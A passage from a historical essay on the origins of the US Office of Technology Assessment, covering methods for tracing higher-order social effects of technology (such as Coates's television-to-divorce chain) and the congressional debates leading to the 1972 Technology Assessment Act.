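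The computer study took six man-months, and he warned readers not to base policy on any of the trial studies. MITRE wrote the method and the trials at the same time, so the trials did not really test a finished procedure. The seventy impacts came from about a dozen published sources. The steps helped O'Neill organize effects that other people had already thought of, but did not particularly help him discover new ones.

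### From television to divorce

The best-known illustration of second-order consequences came from Joseph Coates, who published an article on technology assessment in *The Futurist* in December 1971, ten months before Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act. Alan Porter (1995), in *Technology Assessment*, gave an adapted version of his chain of effects from television:

1. People have a new source of entertainment and information at home.
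2. They stay in more, instead of meeting others at local clubs and bars.
3. Residents meet less often, so they know each other less well. They also depend less on one another for entertainment.
4. Because they are strangers, they find it hard to unite over common problems, and individuals feel isolated from their neighbors.
5. Family members rely on each other for most of their psychological needs.
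6. Husbands and wives cannot meet such heavy demands, become frustrated and may divorce.

No step is absurd, and the first two are close to common sense. The fourth-order effect would probably interest a legislature more than divorce, which gets most of the attention because it comes last and is the most surprising. A town whose residents cannot act together will have trouble with its schools, its roads and much else.

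Porter called the example "semi-serious" and noted that Coates wrote similar chains for the car and the refrigerator, also with divorce as the sixth-order consequence. The shared ending shows a weakness in the method. Each link needs only to sound plausible, so an analyst has many chances over six links to guide the chain toward a chosen result. If three such different machines can all lead to divorce, that result may depend more on the analyst's ingenuity than on the machines.

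Coates contributed a paper on technology assessment to a Marine Technology Society workshop in May 1972, before that year's law was enacted. According to Porter, he led the National Science Foundation's technology assessment program in the 1970s. The program paid for about two dozen full assessments and related studies, and Porter traces the basic academic model of assessment to it.

Coates's widely used definition dates from 1976, four years after the law. As quoted in the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Technology Assessment*, it says that assessment applies when a technology is "introduced, extended, or modified", and it emphasizes consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". These are the hardest effects to establish, whereas Daddario had wanted in 1967 to concentrate on short-term effects that scientists could measure.

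### How to establish that a link exists

In June 1971, Black, an economist at George Washington University, pointed out that nobody can analyze an effect that nobody suspects. The organization behind a program will know about some side effects, but it may keep quiet if it fears for the program. Assessors or interested parties will think of others, but Black considered this way of finding them too "hit and miss".

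Black proposed to separate the search for ideas from the analysis. The assessors would first collect suggestions from as many kinds of people as possible, including people who had never thought about the subject, and file each one by type. Many suggestions would be repeats, so the number of different ideas would level off. The assessors would then screen each idea quickly and pass only the promising ones on for thorough study. He compared the screening to the Patent Office's practice of rejecting perpetual motion machines without examining each design.

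This is more systematic than asking a few experts, but the leveling off could mislead, because it might mean either that the assessors had found nearly all the effects or only that their contributors had run out of ideas. Quick screening also works best when assessors can apply a firm rule, such as a law of physics. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether television weakens marriages, and a busy screener might well have rejected the idea. Black recognized that screening criteria were dangerous and wanted assessors to keep re-examining them.

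Analysts still had to show that a suspected link was real. Black pointed out that model-builders normally simplify by keeping the main relationships and leaving out second-order effects, so existing models were least useful for the effects assessors most needed to trace. Data were often missing as well, because statistical agencies had not collected figures on things nobody considered important.

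To test Coates's second and third links, a researcher would need to know how often neighbors met before and after they bought televisions. Since television reached American towns in different years, the researcher could compare towns that had it with similar towns that did not yet have it. If club attendance fell in both, television was probably not the main cause. This is feasible, but it is a lot of research for one link, and it is possible only once some towns have television. Before then, the analyst has to rely on expert opinion or on analogies with radio or the cinema.

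Black thought professors would steer a doctoral student away from problems like these, but he wanted society to attempt them because they mattered. He advised assessors to give a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

### Putting odds on a chain

Jones had begun to do something similar at MITRE. In *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (1972), he worked through the consequences of raising the compulsory retirement age for federal employees from 70 to 75. For each link, he estimated how likely it was, whether it would increase or decrease the thing affected, how strongly, and how soon. Some effects were easy to guess, such as more competition for jobs, but others were less obvious. Bus companies might have to lower their steps for elderly commuters, and northern cities might face more pressure to clean their air because people with lung complaints would keep working there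 instead of retiring to Arizona.

Coates's chain, at least in Porter's version, has no probabilities. As an illustration only, suppose that each of its six links has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the one before it has held. The first link runs from television itself to the first-order effect. The chance of reaching each order is the product of all the links up to that point:

| Effect reached | Calculation | Chance |
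|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.7 | 70% |
| Second order | 0.7² | 49% |
| Third order | 0.7³ | 34% |
| Fourth order | 0.7⁴ | 24% |
| Fifth order | 0.7⁵ | 17% |
| Sixth order | 0.7⁶ | 12% |

An analyst could be fairly confident of every link and still expect the whole chain to fail about seven times in eight. The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If each link has a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 53 percent chance, but at 50 percent per link the chance falls below 2 percent. Few people could say with confidence which estimate is right for the link between lonely neighbors and demanding spouses.

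The 12 percent is the chance that television leads to divorce by this route, not a forecast of the divorce rate, which could rise for many other reasons. Jones admitted that his diagram had a similar limitation, since it left out other influences on each effect and showed only eleven interactions, while a realistic diagram might need a hundred.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to trace social changes to a single technology. Jones gave another chain that began with man-made fabrics, which reduced the demand for cotton and so for black farm workers in the South. Many of them moved to northern cities, white residents left for the suburbs, and the cities eventually elected black officials. These things happened, but fabrics were only one of several causes, since cotton-picking machines also put farm workers out of a job.

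According to the International Association for Impact Assessment, the historian Joel Tarr concluded in 1977 that it was nearly impossible to predict the full effects of a technological change or how they would interact with wider social and economic forces. Tarr was writing after the Office of Technology Assessment had opened, but the economist Larry Ruff had called assessment impossible before the law creating it passed.

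Tarr's doubt about predicting the whole chain is convincing. A chain with a 12 percent chance of coming true is a poor reason to restrict television, but it can still help with smaller decisions. The early links are much more likely than the late ones, and they can be checked. If a city learns that attendance at its clubs is falling as televisions spread, it has some warning of the later effects while there is time to respond. It might open a community center, which would be worth having even if the link to divorce proved false.

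Writing down the links also makes disagreement more productive, because a critic can reject one without rejecting the rest. Jones thought this was the main advantage of explicit scenarios. For example, a sociologist could dispute the claim that people isolated from their neighbors demand more of their spouses without affecting the first four orders of consequences.

An analyst can also draw up many chains. If ten independent chains each have about a 12 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 71 percent. Real chains would overlap, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Congress could reasonably expect some surprising consequence from a major technology without knowing which. This supports monitoring a technology as it spreads and keeping options open more than it supports acting on any one prediction.

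## Objections, rival proposals and the law of 1972

Daddario's subcommittee heard seventeen witnesses in November and December 1969. According to Physics Today, they agreed that technology assessment was important but had "predictably different ideas" about how to organize it. Sharper objections came in 1970, once people had Daddario's bill to respond to.

### Whether experts should decide

One of the disagreements of 1969 was over the role of experts in technology assessment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history, collects the main statements. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories told the subcommittee that experts must make the assessments. Raphael Kasper of George Washington University replied in effect that most people no longer accepted expert opinion without question, so a new group of experts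 would not be enough. Emmanuel Mesthene of Harvard thought that rule by experts led to technocracy and full participation led to chaos. He was looking for a third way but admitted he had not found one.

Louis Mayo, who had served on the Academy panel, suggested informal public hearings during each assessment. He thought formal hearings would discourage people who were poorly organized or did not realize that a technology would affect them. Informality helps the poorly organized more, since people who do not expect to be affected are unlikely to attend even an informal hearing.

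### Ruff's case for fees

Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, doubted that assessment was useful, harmless or even possible. He told the subcommittee in 1970, Kunkle recounts, that societies were too complex for any committee to determine a technology's direct and derivative effects, "even in the past". He said that the environment lacked a market and that Congress could provide one by making each polluter pay a fee.

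Suppose the government charges $20 for each ton of sulfur a factory releases. A factory that can remove a ton for $12 will do so, while one that would have to spend $50 will pay the fee. Both have a reason to look for cheaper methods, and nobody has to trace the effects of the whole industry.

Ruff's fees were a good remedy for known pollution, but they were not a substitute for early warning. Somebody still has to find out that sulfur is harmful, and roughly how harmful, before setting the fee. Nobody would charge for a trace metal that nobody suspected, and it is hard to see what the fee would be for a data bank that invades people's privacy. Fees would have worked better against the warm water from the Vernon reactor, a hazard that officials already understood.

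Ruff's claim that assessment was impossible is a strong argument against anyone who promises to find every effect. Daddario could have answered that he wanted to concentrate on effects that analysts could predict with reasonable confidence, as he had said in 1967. In the exchange that Kunkle quotes, he instead responded about power, although Ruff's main objection had been about knowledge. He accused Ruff of seeing assessment as "another form of rule and regulation", which was "exactly what we do not intend to do". The committee did not plan to "regulate every gadget that comes down", he said, but to help Congress understand the complicated programs before it.

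### "Technology arrestment"

Daddario's answer was better suited to the critics, many of them from industry, who called the idea "technology arrestment" or "technology harassment". He could point out that his bill gave the proposed office no power to license or forbid anything. Kunkle quotes Leon Green of Lockheed and William Baker of Bell Laboratories, one of whom said that assessment could "subvert the principles at the very heart of democracy".

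Companies still had reason to worry about what Congress would do with the information. In *Technology Assessment No Longer Theoretical*, Krieger (1970) asked readers of *Chemical and Engineering News* to imagine that assessors had studied packaging twenty years earlier and foreseen the solid waste problem. In that case, plastic packaging might have developed differently. Krieger advised companies to take part in assessments from the start, instead of responding later as "an offended or regulated party" when assessments led to laws.

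The 1972 Act listed regulation among the matters on which Congress might use the office's findings. Daddario was right that the assessors would not regulate, but he could not promise that their findings would never lead to regulation, because there would be little point in having the office if no assessment ever changed a law.

The criticism also affected how Daddario presented his proposal. Kunkle finds that Daddario and his colleagues, anxious not to sound like regulators, began to stress the value of independent information for Congress.

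### Green's devil's advocate

Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, objected to Daddario's original plan from the opposite side. In a seminar paper that Kasper edited, he argued that a technology's benefits always have well-financed advocates, while the people worried about its risks are disorganized and often cannot get the facts. He thought that a board of experts that weighed both sides and announced its conclusions would discourage public debate, and that the public, through Congress, should decide which risks to accept for which benefits.

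Green proposed an agency that would look only for a technology's harms and argue them before Congress and the public in ordinary language. He called it a "devil's advocate" and preferred to put it inside Congress, where it could have full access to the government's information. The agency would search for hazards on its own initiative, and he expected it to provide the early warning that regulators lacked.

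Green worried most about technologies that the government sponsored. A private developer has to find customers, and may have to pay for any harm or buy insurance against it. Private insurers would cover a nuclear accident only up to $82 million, which would have deterred investors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government added $500 million and capped total liability at $582 million. A 1956 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated, on pessimistic assumptions, that a serious accident might cause $7 billion in property damage, about twelve times the cap.

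The paper caused an uproar. One participant accused Green of proposing "the complete destruction of civilization", though he later admitted this was perhaps too strong. A government official feared that the agency would give demagogues things to frighten people with. Another official answered that ignorant people were the ones who panicked, and that Green's agency would reduce ignorance. A professor asked why anyone who distrusted scientists' judgments in favor of a technology should trust their judgments against it. Green said that scientists would have an important role, but should not decide questions of "philosophy, morality, and sheer wisdom".

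A member of the Legislative Reference Service doubted that people would want to work for such a one-sided organization. Green agreed that "you could never get anybody to work for it" and said that his paper might therefore be a spoof after all. He conceded too easily, since lawyers argue one side for a living, and a biologist who had spent years worrying about pesticides might have wanted the job.

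A university researcher made a better objection, that benefits do not always have advocates, and cited the car manufacturers' reaction to electric cars. An agency that publicized only harms could help an established industry against a newcomer, just as the Academy panel feared findings of danger could. The risk would be smaller if Congress also received balanced assessments. Almost everyone at the seminar wanted an objective agency, and a smaller number thought an adversary body could work alongside it.

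### Muskie's select committee

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine wanted senators to study the subject themselves. *Senate Resolution 78* (Muskie, 1969) proposed a Select Committee on Technology and the Human Environment, with three senators from each of seven standing committees. The committee would study technological change over the next fifty years and help devise an "early-warning system" against serious injury to people and their environment. Muskie had first introduced the idea in 1966. A subcommittee had since held seven days of hearings, at which all of the roughly thirty witnesses supported the proposal's general purpose.

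The plan's main attraction was its membership. Senators who already worked on farming, housing or transportation would choose questions that mattered to their own committees and take the answers back. Muskie gave the new committee no power over legislation, to avoid threatening the existing ones. He also made it temporary. Under the resolution it would close in January 1973, although Muskie gave the date as January 1972 in his speech. Either date would have left nobody to monitor technologies that appeared afterward, and a study of the next fifty years would soon have needed revision.

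### The Legislative Reference Service

A cheaper option was to give the work to the Legislative Reference Service, whose researchers had just written the Library of Congress' *Technical information for Congress* (1969) for Daddario's subcommittee. According to Hahn and Chalk, the book examined fourteen cases in which Congress had assessed a technology while gathering technical information. It is decent evidence that the Service could analyze a technical controversy, but weaker evidence that it could give early warning, because Congress had already taken up the subject in these cases.

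Lester Jayson, the Service's director, made the case for it in 1970. He testified that his staff routinely studied particular technologies and their effects on society. They could form the core of a larger group, although that group would need more people to manage outside contracts. Sharing buildings, administrators and senior staff would save money, since "two agencies require more support than one".

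Jayson was frank about the disadvantages. Any serious assessment would be controversial, and the Service had no experience of defending its work in public or against interests that wanted to suppress it. It had not testified before committees or criticized executive agencies there. He thought it might build enough credibility by choosing its first tasks carefully and hiring people of high standing. But if it began by avoiding controversy, it would be slow to raise the subjects that most needed attention.

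At one of the 1969 seminars, a participant complained that much of the Service's work dealt with questions "on which answers are wanted tomorrow". He proposed an independent institute that could choose its own subjects, but had no answer when a congressional aide asked who would listen to it.

### From the 1970 bill to the 1972 debate

Daddario's bill of April 1970, H.R. 17046, proposed a separate office inside Congress. A thirteen-member Technology Assessment Board would set its policy, and a director would run it. The President would appoint seven of the board's members from the public, with the Senate's consent. As Krieger described the draft, the office would have $5 million for its first year and would hire outside organizations to do its studies.

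The House Science and Astronautics Committee approved a revised version in September 1970, but a point of order stopped an attempt to bring it to the floor. Daddario then left the House to run for governor of Connecticut, and lost. John Davis of Georgia took over the subcommittee and the bill, which reached the House as H.R. 10243 on 8 February 1972.

Several Republicans asked why Congress needed another organization. H. R. Gross of Iowa called it "one more boondoggling board" and suggested giving the job to the General Accounting Office, which audited government spending for Congress. John Rousselot of California preferred to add staff to the science committee. Davis replied that technology raised problems for almost every committee, so giving the work to one would cause disputes over jurisdiction. Charles Mosher, a Republican who supported the bill, said that the General Accounting Office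 examined programs "after the water is over the dam", whereas the bill was meant to anticipate consequences. He added that the Legislative Reference Service, by then renamed the Congressional Research Service, lacked the right kind of competence or interests.

These were good answers about the existing agencies, but they did not rule out expanding one of them, which Jayson had thought Congress could do.

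### Brooks's amendment

Other members feared for their own authority. Delbert Latta of Ohio objected to a committee report that called the Board a "policymaking body", and Davis quickly agreed that the phrase was unfortunate. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, then attacked the Board's membership, which by this time had eleven places, four of them for members of Congress. Brooks argued that the President would control the four public members, the Comptroller General and the director of the Congressional Research Service. Those six, he said, would choose the office's director, giving the President a majority of "7 to 4".

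Brooks's count was questionable because it assumed that the Comptroller General and the director of the Congressional Research Service would side with the White House. The President would appoint the public members, but these two officials ran agencies that worked for Congress.

Brooks proposed a Board made up entirely of members of Congress. His amendment also took away the director's power to start assessments, so only the Board or a committee could request one. The House accepted it by 29 votes to 19 and then passed the bill by 256 to 118.

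At Senate hearings in March, Davis asked for equal representation for the two parties, a public advisory council and a stronger director. Brooks insisted that Congress "can not allow any staff member to initiate activities". The Senate restored part of what the House had removed. It let the director start assessments "in consultation with the Board" and created a council with ten public members, but the council would act only when the Board asked.

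The Board's membership changed as follows:

| Version | Members of Congress | Public members | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6698, 1967 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H.R. 17046, April 1970 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| H.R. 18469, July 1970 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| H.R. 10243 as reported, August 1971 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| H.R. 10243 as the House passed it, February 1972 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology Assessment Act, October 1972 | 12 | 0 | 1 (no vote) |

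The Senate passed its version without debate on 14 September 1972. After minor changes in conference, the House gave final approval on 4 October, and Nixon signed the Act on 13 October. George Miller, the chairman of the full committee, noted that this was only the third time Congress had set up an independent body to serve its own needs.

### What remained of early warning

The September 1970 bill was meant to give Congress "early warning" of technology's probable effects. In the Act the phrase became "early indications", which is milder but means much the same. The Office still had to look for beneficial and adverse effects, compare other ways of reaching the same goal, and say where more research was needed.

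The larger change was that the Act let the director propose an assessment without waiting for a committee to request one. But he had to consult a Board of twelve members of Congress, who could also remove him. If he heard that a new pesticide stayed in the soil, for example, he could propose a study of it, but he might choose another subject if several Board members represented farming states.

Public access to the Office's reports also became less certain. The House bill had provided that they "shall be made freely available to the public", with exceptions for secrecy. The Act provided only that they "may be made available", while committees were sure to receive them, so Congress could receive a warning that the public never saw.

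Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle* observes that the law followed the Academy panel's recommendations in many respects. Like the body the panel had proposed, the Office could study but not regulate, and it would hire outsiders for much of its work. The law combined the two designs the panel had offered Congress by putting something close to a joint committee in charge of a professional office. But it left out the ombudsmen the panel had proposed, and its public council was a poor substitute.

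### Kunkle's explanation

Kunkle argues that Congress created the Office mainly because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch. He accepts that the idea of assessment grew out of concern about the environment, but he doubts that the bill would have passed on that basis alone.

The debate contains much evidence for his view. Davis said that the bill would provide information "for the Congress, not for the executive branch". Mosher complained that executive experts left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". Brooks's amendment changed the Board for the same reason, and the change is hard to explain as an environmental measure.

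The votes are less conclusive. Only 48 members voted on the amendment, compared with 374 on the bill, so that vote is a poor guide to what most supporters wanted. On final passage, Democrats favored the bill by 180 to 39, while Republicans split, with 76 for and 79 against. This pattern is consistent with Democrats wanting to strengthen Congress against a Republican president, but also with Republicans simply disliking spending money on a new agency, as Gross and Rousselot did.

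The argument for early warning also persisted. Hahn and Chalk record that supporters in the House expected assessments to reveal harmful consequences before the government spent money on a technology. In the same debate where he complained about executive experts, Mosher called anticipating consequences the "essence" of the legislation.

Mosher was still making both points in June 1974, as vice-chairman of the Board. Physics Today's *Calls for a new White House science and technology council* (1974) reported his remarks to a meeting of public interest groups. He said that early warning against technology's dangers was "one of our roles", but that the Board was also stressing the discovery of "positive opportunities". He added that Congress needed technical advice to balance the expertise of the executive branch.

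Kunkle's explanation is convincing on how Congress designed the Office, especially the all-congressional Board, but less so on why members wanted assessments at all. Congress could have hired scientists to check the executive's figures without asking them to look for indirect effects. Daddario's subcommittee had added that task in 1966, and it was still in the law Nixon signed.
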